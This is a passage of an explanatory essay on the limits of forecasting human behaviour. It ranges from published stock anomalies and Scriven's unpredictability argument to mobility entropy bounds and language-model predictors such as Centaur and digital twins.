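It is hard to measure how much a forecast changes an outcome, because people hear many other things at the same time. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) discusses election betting, where odds that make one candidate look certain to win might keep that candidate's supporters at home or motivate the other side. Donors and journalists also follow polls, debates and one another, so researchers can't easily isolate the effect of the odds.

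Financial research offers a better test, because each discovery has a publication date. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 published patterns that had predicted which shares would earn more than others. If investors learn of a pattern, they buy the favoured shares. This raises the price and leaves less to gain later, so publishing the forecast makes it less accurate.

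The patterns might also have weakened because some were flukes in the original data. To separate the two causes, McLean and Pontiff looked at the gap between the end of each study's data and the study's publication. Returns from trading on the patterns were 26% lower than in the original data during that gap, and 58% lower after publication. They treat the 26% as the most that flukes could explain, and attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who had learned of the research. A pattern that originally earned 1% a month would on average earn 0.74% in the gap and 0.42% after publication.

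Later work has made it less certain that patterns in stock returns fade because investors trade on published research. Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the globe*, studied 241 patterns in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Trading may cost too much elsewhere for investors to remove the patterns. Andrew Chen, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Tom Zimmermann (2022) raised a more serious doubt in *Does peer-reviewed research help predict stock returns?* They searched 29,000 accounting ratios mechanically and found that the resulting patterns faded about as much, and about as fast, as published ones. Something other than publication may therefore explain much of the decline. But many of the mechanically found patterns resembled published ones, so investors who traded on the research could have weakened both.

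Researchers can control which predictions people hear in an experiment. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, asked 201 people to choose five times between taking two boxes and taking only the second. The first box always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI system had supposedly predicted that the person would take it alone, and nothing if the system had predicted that they would take both. In reality, each participant was shown the same prediction after every choice, one box for some participants and two for others.

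Over the five rounds, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the predictions never changed. The rise came from participants for whom the system always predicted two boxes, because more and more of them took both. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. But these participants kept finding the second box empty, so they could have learned to take the dollar in the first box as well without believing that the system could predict them.

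### Someone determined to defeat the predictor

Investors who trade on a published pattern don't care whether they prove its discoverers wrong. Morgenstern considered a case in which someone does want a prediction to fail. Sherlock Holmes is fleeing by train to Dover, pursued by his enemy Moriarty. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, Holmes should get off earlier. Moriarty should foresee this, so Holmes should stay on to Dover, but Moriarty should foresee that too, and the reasoning never ends.

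Scriven used this kind of situation to prove that some choices are unpredictable in principle. In his example, an "avoider" can turn their head left or right and cares more about defeating a predictor than about which way they turn. The avoider knows everything the predictor knows and has time to work out what follows from it. If that information implies that the avoider will turn left, the avoider works this out and turns right. The information has then led to a false conclusion, so some of it must have been false. If all of it is true, it can't imply which way the avoider will turn.

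Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because the person trying to prove it wrong can calculate it. Scriven thought this made his result stronger than the familiar point about published forecasts, which still allows a correct prediction to be made in secret. He didn't think the result disproved determinism, since the choice could still have causes that would explain it afterwards.

The predictor can't solve the problem by working out a prediction and then reversing it, because the avoider can copy the reversal, along with any further changes, and do the opposite of the final prediction. A third person who watches both of them might predict the avoider correctly, but only if the avoider doesn't know what that person knows or doesn't mind being predicted by them.

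In their 1966 paper *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, the philosophers David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a gap in Scriven's proof. Scriven assumed that the predictor and the avoider could both finish their calculations. But the predictor has to work through the avoider's reasoning, which includes a copy of the predictor's own, and the avoider has to work through the predictor's reasoning in the same way. How much calculation each needs therefore depends on how much the other does, and there may be no amounts that let both finish.

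If the avoider runs out of time first, the avoider never discovers the prediction and has to choose in some other way, which the predictor can foresee. If the predictor runs out of time first, there is no prediction, but only because this predictor was too slow. Some predictor could have enough computing power to predict any given avoider, just as some avoider could have enough to escape any given predictor. But Scriven needed a single avoider whom no possible predictor could predict. Lewis and Richardson accept that an avoider with unlimited time would meet this requirement. They show, however, that unless both the avoider and the predictor can finish, an avoider whom no one could predict would have to be able to calculate without end, which they deny is possible even in principle.

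Their reply refutes a claim about every possible predictor, but it is little help to someone who has to announce a forecast. An avoider who hears the forecast needs only the wish to do the opposite and doesn't have to calculate anything. An avoider who doesn't hear it can choose between two options by tossing a fair coin, which limits any predictor to a success rate of one half.

Scriven accepted that his argument doesn't apply to people who don't want to prove the predictor wrong. For example, a compulsive gambler may still go back to the casino after hearing a friend predict it.

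## Which human behaviour can be predicted well?

Many of the most accurate forecasts of human behaviour are of totals. For example, a casino may not know whether a particular gambler will return next week, but it can forecast fairly well how many people will come. Other highly accurate forecasts are of routines, such as where someone will be at three in the morning.

### Why totals are steadier than individuals

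In the earlier group, each person has a 30% chance of voting. If N of them decide independently, meaning that knowing one person's choice doesn't help predict another's, the expected number of voters is 0.3N, with a standard deviation of √(0.21N), where 0.21 is the irreducible error for one person.

| People | Expected voters | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of expected voters |
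|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 4.6 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 46 | 1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 458 | 0.15% |

When a group is a hundred times larger, the typical error in predicting its number of voters is only ten times larger, because people who vote unexpectedly are mostly offset by people who unexpectedly don't. For the same reason, a person's average behaviour over many occasions is easier to predict than their behaviour on a single occasion.

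Turnout in a large group can be predicted well even if its members differ. If 10,000 people each independently have a 30% chance of voting, about 3,000 will vote, with a standard deviation of 46. If half have a 10% chance and half a 50% chance, the expected turnout is the same and the standard deviation falls to 41. But averaging over many people doesn't reduce the error from a change that affects all of them. If a close race raises turnout to 60%, the forecast of 3,000 voters will be about 3,000 too low.

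### Quetelet's crime statistics and the physics of gases

In 1781 the French astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace counted the boys and girls born in Paris and explained their nearly equal numbers as the result of chance. Many people had seen this balance as God's way of providing everyone with a spouse. *The physical modelling of society* (Ball, 2002) describes how the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet learned of such regularities when he came to study in Paris in 1823. Quetelet then looked for them in crime, marriage and suicide, and concluded that "the greater the number of individuals, the more the individual will is submerged".

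In *Sur l'homme* (1835), Quetelet reported that French courts had tried 6,988 people for serious crimes in 1826, 6,929 in 1827, 7,396 in 1828 and 7,373 in 1829. The courts convicted 61 or 62% of the accused each year. The English historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who made Quetelet's ideas famous in the 1850s, listed 266, 256, 247, 213 and 229 suicides in London for 1846 to 1850.

If these rare events resulted from independent decisions, the standard deviation of each yearly total would be roughly the square root of that total. For the suicides, that is about 16. The actual figure was 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For the trials, it is about 85, but the actual figure was nearly 250. The number of trials still varied by only a few per cent, but something must have changed for many people at once, such as the price of bread or how strict the police were.

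A steady statistical total doesn't require individuals to act in certain ways to fill a quota. In the turnout example, nobody has to vote because others have stayed at home. Buckle sometimes seemed to imply otherwise, which alarmed people who believed in free will. The American writer Ralph Waldo Emerson joked that by Buckle's logic the magazine *Punch* "makes exactly one capital joke per week".

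The physicist James Clerk Maxwell read Buckle's book and found it "bumptious" but original. Maxwell was trying to understand gases, whose molecules collide too often for anyone to follow them individually. He studied averages instead, and assumed that the molecules' velocities followed the same bell curve that Quetelet had applied to people. In 1872 Ludwig Boltzmann showed that the molecules of a gas must settle into this pattern. He compared the gas laws to the steady profits of insurance companies, which also depend on many separate events. Ball suggests that Maxwell might not have dared to give up tracing individual causes without the evidence from social statistics that averages could follow laws of their own.

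### When people influence one another

Independence matters much more than it may seem. If the choices of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the share who vote is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.21}{N}\,\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big)}$$

With 10,000 people and no correlation, this is 0.46 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.01, it is 4.6 points, and about the same even with a million people. Such a weak correlation would be useless for predicting one person's vote from another's, but it removes nearly all the benefit of a larger group.

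Such correlations can come from a shared cause. The forecaster Nate Silver, quoted by the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger, estimated that polls in the 2020 American election understated Donald Trump's support by three to four points, both nationally and in swing states. Averaging more polls would not have removed an error that most of them shared.

People can also copy one another, so that a small early lead grows. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* using Music Lab, a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download the songs. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly divided the rest into eight "worlds" and also showed them how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each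 song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

This let the researchers repeat the same process eight times. The eight groups differed only by chance, so any forecast based on the songs and the kind of people taking part would have been the same for all of them. But the results differed more between these groups than between random halves of the group that saw no download counts. Popular songs also became more popular, and unpopular ones less popular. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid.

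The best songs, judged by their popularity among people who chose independently, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. The others could finish almost anywhere. In a 2007 *New York Times* article, Duncan Watts gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th among people choosing independently, but first in one world and 40th in another.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the download counts so that the least popular songs appeared the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

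Real music markets may be harder to predict than Music Lab's, since advertising and friends probably influence people more than a download count does. But a record company usually knows how an artist's earlier songs sold, whereas Music Lab deliberately used bands without a following.

### How far will a post spread?

*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) used such track records for millions of people. The researchers tried to predict how many times users would share each of 852 million Twitter posts containing links from February 2015. They trained their models on the first three weeks of the month and tested them on the last week.

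The best model had an out-of-sample R² of 0.42, or 0.48 for the 183 million posts with complete information. Features of the content alone, such as its topic and how widely earlier posts of the same link had spread, gave an R² of less than 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave nearly 0.2. The most useful feature was the average number of shares the user's previous posts had received, which predicted almost as well by itself as all the features together.

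In an earlier Twitter study, forecasts for individual posts had an R² of only about 0.34, but average forecasts matched average outcomes closely, with an R² of 0.98. A company that pays for thousands of posts could therefore forecast their combined reach much better than the reach of any single post.

Martin and colleagues simulated posts spreading through a network of seven million users to find out how much of the error might be due to chance. If all posts were equally infectious, a forecaster who knew this and knew which user had started each post could reach an R² of about 0.93. If infectiousness typically varied by 15% around a low average, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster knew each post's exact infectiousness. This is probably because the more infectious posts sometimes spread very widely and sometimes die out at once. Unlike differences between voters,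 which made their total slightly steadier, differences between posts made success harder to predict.

The simulated limits depend on a greatly simplified model of how people share things, so they don't show that 0.48 is close to the limit for Twitter. The success of a single feature doesn't show this either, because a more informative feature may be missing.

A post's final reach is much easier to predict after it has been spreading for a while, as are a film's total earnings after its opening weekend. Martin and colleagues call this use of early results "peeking". It can help a studio decide how many cinemas to book, but it comes too late to help the studio choose which film to make.

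### Where will a phone user be next?

Habit can make even one person's behaviour predictable. *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) analysed three months of phone records from 45,000 people. Each call was linked to the nearest phone mast, which placed the caller within an area of about 3 square kilometres. For each hour of the week, the researchers found the place where each person had been most often. On average, people were there about 70% of the time, rising to about 90% at night. The researchers used the same records to choose these places and to test them, so predictions for later weeks might be slightly less accurate.

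Another figure from the same study, 93%, became famous. It is an upper bound on predictability, which Song and colleagues calculated from the entropy of people's movements. Northeastern University's *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010) reported the figure, but nobody had predicted anything with that accuracy, and the researchers wrote that making actual predictions was beyond their goals.

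Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among 64 equally likely places has six. Once Song and colleagues accounted for the order and timing of a typical person's movements, only 0.8 bits of uncertainty remained about where that person would be in the next hour. That is equivalent to a choice among 2^0.8, or about 1.7, equally likely places.

To turn this into a limit on accuracy, let Π be the chance that the best possible guess is right, and N the number of places the person visits. For any given Π, the entropy is highest if the other N − 1 places are all equally likely. The actual entropy S can't be higher than that, so the greatest accuracy compatible with it is the value of Π that solves

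$$S = -\Pi\log_2\Pi-(1-\Pi)\log_2(1-\Pi)+(1-\Pi)\log_2(N-1)$$

With S = 0.8 and N = 64, Π is about 0.93.

The achievable accuracy may be much lower than the bound, because the other places are rarely all equally likely. Suppose someone has visited 64 places, but in any given hour has a 75% chance of being in one of them and a 25% chance of being in one other. The entropy is 0.81 bits, so the bound is again about 93%, but even the best possible forecast would be right only 75% of the time.

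Counting only the places a person could reach next tightens the bound. In this example there are two, so setting N = 2 in the formula gives the correct limit of 75%. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reviews work by Smith and colleagues that applied this idea to real movements and lowered the bound by more than 30% in some cases.

The entropy is an estimate. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) warns that the usual method, which measures how far a computer can compress the list of places, tends to overestimate entropy when the record is short, which makes the bound too low. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) describes a team that put the bound at 88% but then predicted some people's movements more accurately than that. The team thought these people's habits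 had changed over time.

### Staying put and going somewhere new

Predicting where someone will be in an hour is often easy because they will still be in the same place. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and González, 2016) separates this from predicting where people go when they move. The study followed 454 students at a Danish university, whose phones recorded their location every 15 minutes, usually to within about 20 metres.

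| | Upper bound | Accuracy achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Location 15 minutes later | about 95% | about 70% |
| Next place visited | about 68% | below 45% |

For the first task, guessing that the student would stay put did about as well as a model that had learned each student's movements. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) similarly estimates that movement between places can be predicted with at most about 71% accuracy, and concludes that the higher figures mostly reflect people staying where they are.

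Between a fifth and a quarter of the students' moves were to places they had not visited before during the study. A model that chooses only among known places must get all of these moves wrong. The students kept visiting about four new places a week, and they went to about 70% of all their places only once.

Cuttone and colleagues also tried to predict when a student would go somewhere new. If 20 out of 100 moves are to new places, their best model would flag about 13 of them, but would also wrongly flag about 30 of the 80 moves to familiar places. Students may be unusually hard to predict, since their classes move around and they have no single workplace.

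Predictions can be very accurate if they don't have to be precise. Xu and colleagues describe a study of 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire in which simple models were right over 90% of the time, but Cuttone and colleagues point out that the models only had to predict the county where someone would end the day. More data doesn't always help. In another study that Xu and colleagues review, combining people's Foursquare and Instagram check-ins did not make their next location noticeably more predictable. People checked in on Foursquare during their routine and on Instagram at places they wanted to show off.

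### Can social scientists forecast social trends?

National averages of people's attitudes combine so many individuals that chance differences between them should mostly cancel out, leaving any change they share to be forecast. Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, held two tournaments to test how well social scientists could forecast such changes. Teams received about three years of monthly American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, support for each political party, political polarisation and racial bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams forecast the 12 months from May 2020. Six months later, 120 teams, some of them new, used more recent data to forecast the remaining six months.

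Grossmann and colleagues compared these forecasts with three simple rules: using the average of past values, continuing from the latest value with random changes like those in the past, and extending a straight line. The social scientists were significantly more accurate than all three rules on only one of the 12 measures in the first tournament and five in the second. Beating all three is a demanding test, because a different rule may happen to do best on each measure. The scientists did better than the average performance of the three rules on three measures in the first tournament and seven in the second. In the first tournament, they did better than 802 members of the public on only four measures.

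The tournaments were held during the COVID-19 pandemic, which makes it hard to know how accurately the scientists would forecast in quieter times. Many measures moved unusually in the first six months and then began to return to normal. As a result, the first tournament's forecasts were less accurate for the first half of the year than for the second, although the second half was further away. For teams that entered both tournaments, six more months of data reduced the typical error for the same later months from about 2.5 to 2.0 times the usual monthly change.

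About half the teams relied on theory or intuition alone, and they were less accurate than those that used the past data. Simpler models also did better than complex ones. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* reports a more successful attempt, based on a theory about which moral arguments persuade people. Its forecasts for 60 survey questions in 2021 had an average squared error 9% lower than that of a benchmark chosen in advance, but extending past trends worked just as well.

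### Conditions that favour prediction

Forecasts of human behaviour tend to be most accurate under six conditions:

- **A short horizon.** There is less time for circumstances to change, and the forecaster can start from what the person is doing now.
- **Habit.** People who repeat the same week reveal what they will do next. This lasts until something interrupts the routine, as when one of the Danish students moved home after 20 weeks.
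- **Strong constraints.** Ball points out that drivers have complicated minds, but nearly all of them try to keep to the correct side of the road and avoid collisions.
- **Independence.** Individual surprises cancel out only if people are not copying one another or responding to the same event.
- **Many people or occasions.** A railway can forecast the number of passengers on Monday's eight o'clock train without knowing who they will be.
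- **No reason to react.** The phone users gained nothing by being somewhere unexpected. A burglar who learned that the police were using such a forecast would have good reason to change their routine.

These conditions do not always occur together. The tournament's measures were averages over many people, but the pandemic affected all those people at once. A student's journey to class may be a strong habit, but where the student eats that evening depends on friends who haven't yet decided where to go.

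## Can models trained on very large records of behaviour predict new situations?

A model built from phone locations accepts only locations, so it can't forecast how a student will vote or share out a prize. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have learned from more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. They accept any situation described in words, so researchers can use them to forecast behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

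The meaning of a good score depends on what was new in the test. A model may have to predict the behaviour of new people on a familiar task, familiar kinds of people on a new task, or people who have had time to adapt to a change. Language models do well with new people, but their results on new tasks are uneven. There is very little evidence about how well they predict behaviour after people adapt.

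### How a language model forecasts a choice

A language model takes some text and gives a probability to each word that might come next. To forecast a choice, researchers describe an experiment up to the moment when a participant must press B or C, and read off the probabilities of the two letters. They have three main ways of bringing these probabilities closer to human behaviour:

- **Fine-tuning.** They train the model further on records of experiments, so that it gives higher probabilities to the choices people really made.
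- **Describing a person.** They leave the model as it is and tell it to answer as, say, a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio.
- **Supplying one person's past answers.** They give the model a real person's interview or survey answers, then have it answer new questions as that person. Researchers call the result a digital twin.

### Centaur

The best-known fine-tuned model is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They started with Meta's Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and trained it further on Psych-101. This dataset contains, in text form, 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In one experiment people choose between slot machines, and in another they pick the odd one out of three objects.

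The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Before forecasting each choice, Centaur received the person's earlier choices in the same session. Its score depends on the probability p that it gave to the choice the person actually made, averaged over n choices:

$$\text{score} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44 on new people, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.44, or 64%. The table converts all the 2025 scores in this way.

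| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar tasks | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none available |

The new cover story replaced the spaceships in a game about finding treasure with magic carpets. The test with three slot machines was also fairly similar to the training data, since Psych-101 included games with two machines and games with more than three. Logical reasoning was less similar. Centaur predicted people's answers better than Llama did, but still gave a low probability to most of the answers they chose.

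For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled a larger collection, Psych-201, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people better than the model it was built from, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Psychologists would usually call this a small effect, but it is evidence that fine-tuning on some experiments helps to predict others.

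### Does Centaur rely on shortcuts?

People often repeat or alternate their choices, so a model might predict the next choice without using any details of the task. Xie and Zhu (2025) raised this concern in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* after finding that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when they removed most of the task information.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks it had predicted best. They replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time, whatever else the text contained. Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding concluded that it doesn't truly understand instructions. But the text also showed participants pressing other keys, so a good forecaster would have had reason to ignore the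 order. Centaur's accuracy also fell when the instructions were wrong or missing, so it made some use of them.

A broader test gives more support to Centaur's method. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained their own models on Psych-101 and removed different parts of the text in 27 experiments. The models scored 84% without the instructions, on a scale where 100% is the accuracy with the full text and 0% is chance. The score fell to −12% when vague phrases such as "some points" replaced what participants had seen and won, and to −26% when only the past choices were left.

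Past choices alone were therefore not enough to predict behaviour well in most of these experiments. However, a score below chance means that the altered text, which was unlike anything in the models' training data, pushed their predictions towards wrong answers. The drop may therefore exaggerate how much of their usual accuracy comes from the details of the task.

Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that it lacks basic human limits and behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. The journalist Cathleen O'Grady (2025) reports, for example, that it can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that other language models came close to Centaur's accuracy on one well-known task when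 given only a description of how the task worked. They argue that matching people's choices doesn't show that a model reaches them in the same way.

How a model works can matter even to a forecaster who cares only about accuracy. A model without human memory limits could predict people's behaviour well with a short list but fail badly when those limits start to matter, for example if an experimenter doubles the list's length.

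### Do larger models and more data help?

Model size makes little difference to predictions of new people's choices in familiar tasks. Oh and Gobet's models ranged from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, and one with 600 million could match their reproduction of Centaur, which is more than a hundred times larger. Across the eight models they could compare most fairly, the typical probability assigned to the choice a person actually made ranged only from 58% to 60%.

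On 18 new experiments, the same eight models ranged from 36% to 45%, and larger models did better. On familiar tasks, all 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model that had not been fine-tuned, but only three did so on the new ones.

Each doubling of the number of participants from the same experiments helped less than the last, just as extra people had added little to the Dutch birth forecasts. Oh and Gobet think the models may be close to the limit of what anyone could predict in these tasks from what the text contains, but they acknowledge that the limit could instead come from the training method. Adding a wider range of experiments would probably help more with new tasks than adding more people to the old ones, although they have not tested this.

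Newer models are not always better at predicting people. Binz and colleagues found in 2026 that the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant makes its predictions of human choices slightly worse. On average, predictions were worse by 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. In one family of models, the decline from instruction training grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. Models without this training kept improving. A plausible reason is that developers train assistants to give correct answers even to questions that people often get wrong.

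### Predicting the next choice and producing a whole sequence

Suppose a player chooses one slot machine 50 times and then chooses the other machine 50 times. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right 98 times out of 99. But if the rule is used to generate all the choices after the first, it will never switch machines.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on a game with two machines. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swapped without warning. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did when given a player's real history. When Centaur played by itself, it switched only weakly after the swap, and in some runs it never switched. Llama switched more naturally.

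The choices in this test came from a standard mathematical model of learning rather than from people, so the comparison is indirect. But in other experiments, people did switch within several rounds. Centaur also made many more errors than people in a card-sorting test where the rule changes unexpectedly. That test was not in Centaur's training data.

Binz and colleagues had already let Centaur play a different slot-machine game by itself, and found in 2025 that it scored about as many points as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues used the same game and found that, unlike people, Centaur did not explore more when it had more rounds left, so a model can match people's total scores without making similar choices.

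If a model depends on data about each person's last choice, this matters most when forecasting new situations. The model can follow a change in behaviour after it begins, but someone planning a new policy needs to know about the change beforehand.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

Researchers can also predict an experiment's result by having a language model play many different people and comparing its average answers under two conditions. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024). They used 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects and were at least as good as people's forecasts.

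GPT-4 might have been reproducing the results of some of these experiments from its training data. The researchers therefore checked its accuracy separately on unpublished studies that could not have been in that data. Accuracy remained high, so memorisation can't explain the result. The economist Steve Bickley notes that a study led by Ashokkumar on the same question has since appeared in *Nature*.

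A correlation measures how well a model's forecasts separate large effects from small ones, but not whether the forecasts are the right size. If every forecast were twice the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. The forecasts are also for averages over many people, which are usually easier to predict than one person's response.

Later studies have extended this work to other kinds of experiment:

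- Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reported 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 experiments in everyday settings. Experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas were harder to predict. All 276 came from well-known economics publications, which the model may have read.
- Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies it had not seen, its predicted spread of answers was 26% closer to the real one than that of the same model without fine-tuning.
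- Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulated groups discussing foreign policy. Their November 2026 results matched the direction of the human effects in all three experiments on individuals and in five of six comparisons for groups.

Random guessing would get at least five out of six directions right about 11% of the time, so the group result is encouraging but weak. The human experiments also date from 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model used in the simulation. Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which treatments to test on people. This is sensible because the experiment will then reveal any mistakes.

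GPT-4 and GPT-4o are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Newer models may forecast experiments better, but the losses from assistant training are a reason to test whether they do.

### How well do digital twins predict one person?

People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, so a fair test compares a digital twin's accuracy with the person's own consistency. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes twins that Park and colleagues built in 2024 from interviews and surveys. The twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a large American survey, 86% as well as the people themselves did on a retest.

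Another set of twins in the same 2026 paper was 71.7% accurate. That is about 87.7% of the retest figure, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time. But these twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers tested.

These percentages can make a twin seem more personal than it is. Suppose 70% of people answer yes to a question, and people repeat their own answers 82% of the time. A model that always answers yes will be right for 70% of people, which is 85% of the rate at which people repeat their own answers, even though it uses no information about any individual. To show that a twin reflects a particular person, researchers need to compare its accuracy with that of this kind of guess.

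*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) made such a comparison for personality questionnaires. In results from November 2026, many models' predictions stayed close to what they would have predicted for people in general, even when their average error was low. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

Short descriptions of people help even less. In 2026, Binz and colleagues added facts such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnosis to the Psych-201 transcripts. The effect on predictions of individual choices ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. It was no larger in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. The transcripts also contained each person's earlier choices, which may already have given the model much of the information that age would provide.

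Oh and Gobet point out that neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 tracks the same people across experiments. Researchers therefore can't use these datasets to test whether a model given someone's gambling choices can predict how that person will sort cards. The students Mischel and Peake studied were hard to predict across different kinds of behaviour, and millions more choices from different people in each experiment will not show whether language models can do better.

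### Choosing prompts with a theory

Simulated people also tend to be too alike. *General Social Agents* (March 2026 version) gives the example of a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels. Both receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels. Among 108 students, the most common requests were 17 and 18, and 12% asked for 19. When GPT-4o played 1,000 times without special instructions, it asked for 19 in 87% of games.

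The researchers tried to correct this with a theory about how far ahead people think. The simplest player asks for 20. A player who expects this asks for 19, one who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. They used the theory in three steps:

1. They wrote ten prompts, most of which described people who think a certain number of steps ahead, and found the mixture that best matched the students' requests. Nearly half the simulated players in this mixture varied between one and three steps.
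2. They tested the same mixture on two versions of the game with different payments. Its predicted spread of requests was much closer to the real one than GPT-4o's, reducing a standard measure of mismatch by 84% and 71%.
3. They used it, unchanged, to forecast four new games before anyone had played them. When 955 people then played, the mismatch was 53% to 73% lower than for GPT-4o without the prompts.

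The second step guards against overfitting. The researchers also made a set of players who each always picked the same number, in proportions that matched the students' choices exactly. These players fitted the original game perfectly but were mostly no better than ordinary GPT-4o at predicting the other versions, because they made the same requests whatever the payments were. Testing them on held-back student answers from the original game would not have exposed this overfitting.

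For a larger test, the researchers defined 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the payments and the bonus rules. They drew about 1,500 at random and collected choices from 4,249 people, each of whom played one game once. The table shows the probability that the theory-based players and other methods assigned to people's actual choices.

| Compared with | Typical ratio of probabilities |
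|---|---|
| GPT-4o without the prompts | 1.54 |
| A standard model of how far ahead people think | 1.48 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 |
| Giving every option the same probability | 1.22 |

The theory-based players did best, but their lead over equal probabilities was modest. These ratios also imply that equal probabilities beat ordinary GPT-4o and both established theories. Because the games were sampled at random, the results support conclusions about all 883,320 games, but not about games with other kinds of rule or choices outside games, such as whether to change jobs.

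### Behaviour after people adapt

Since each person played only once, these results concern first reactions. People who played the same game every day might learn to ask for different amounts, and the prompts that predicted their first choices might not predict later ones.

*General Social Agents* suggests that simulated people are less vulnerable to the Lucas critique than traditional models, if they are vulnerable at all, because a language model can interpret a new policy and reason about its effects. Given a description of a £6 bridge toll, a language model can forecast that some drivers will take the train, even if all its records of those drivers predate the toll. But the paper's experiments don't show that it could forecast how many drivers will have switched a year later, after some have tried the train and others have copied their colleagues.

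None of these studies isolates behaviour after people have adapted to a new rule in everyday life. Namazova and colleagues' slot-machine test comes closest, but it covers only a few dozen rounds of a game, and Centaur did poorly on it. Some of the 276 field experiments may have lasted long enough for people to adapt, but an overall accuracy of 78% doesn't show how well the model predicted those cases.

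A direct test would record a model's forecast before a new rule takes effect and compare it with what people do months later. More data from before the change might not be enough to make the forecast accurate, since even unlimited observations of an ideal decision-maker sometimes don't determine what it would choose in a changed environment. But a language model could also draw on what it has read about other rules and how people got round them.

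The Kenyan phone experiment would be a good template for such a test. Researchers could ask a language model to predict how hard people will find it to change each kind of phone use, and then how their calls and texts will change once they know the scoring rule. The people Björkegren and colleagues asked about this guessed poorly, so a language model could do better without being very accurate.

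## Is the difference between people and physical systems one of kind or of degree?

Forecasts of how people will respond to an unfamiliar rule may be poor only because the data and theories are poor, as astronomers' once were. If so, people differ from planets in degree, because they have more of what also makes the weather hard to predict, such as conditions that no one can fully measure and many interacting causes. The difference is one of kind if people have some feature that no physical system has and that would make some forecasts fail however much data anyone collected.

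### Mill's comparison with the tides

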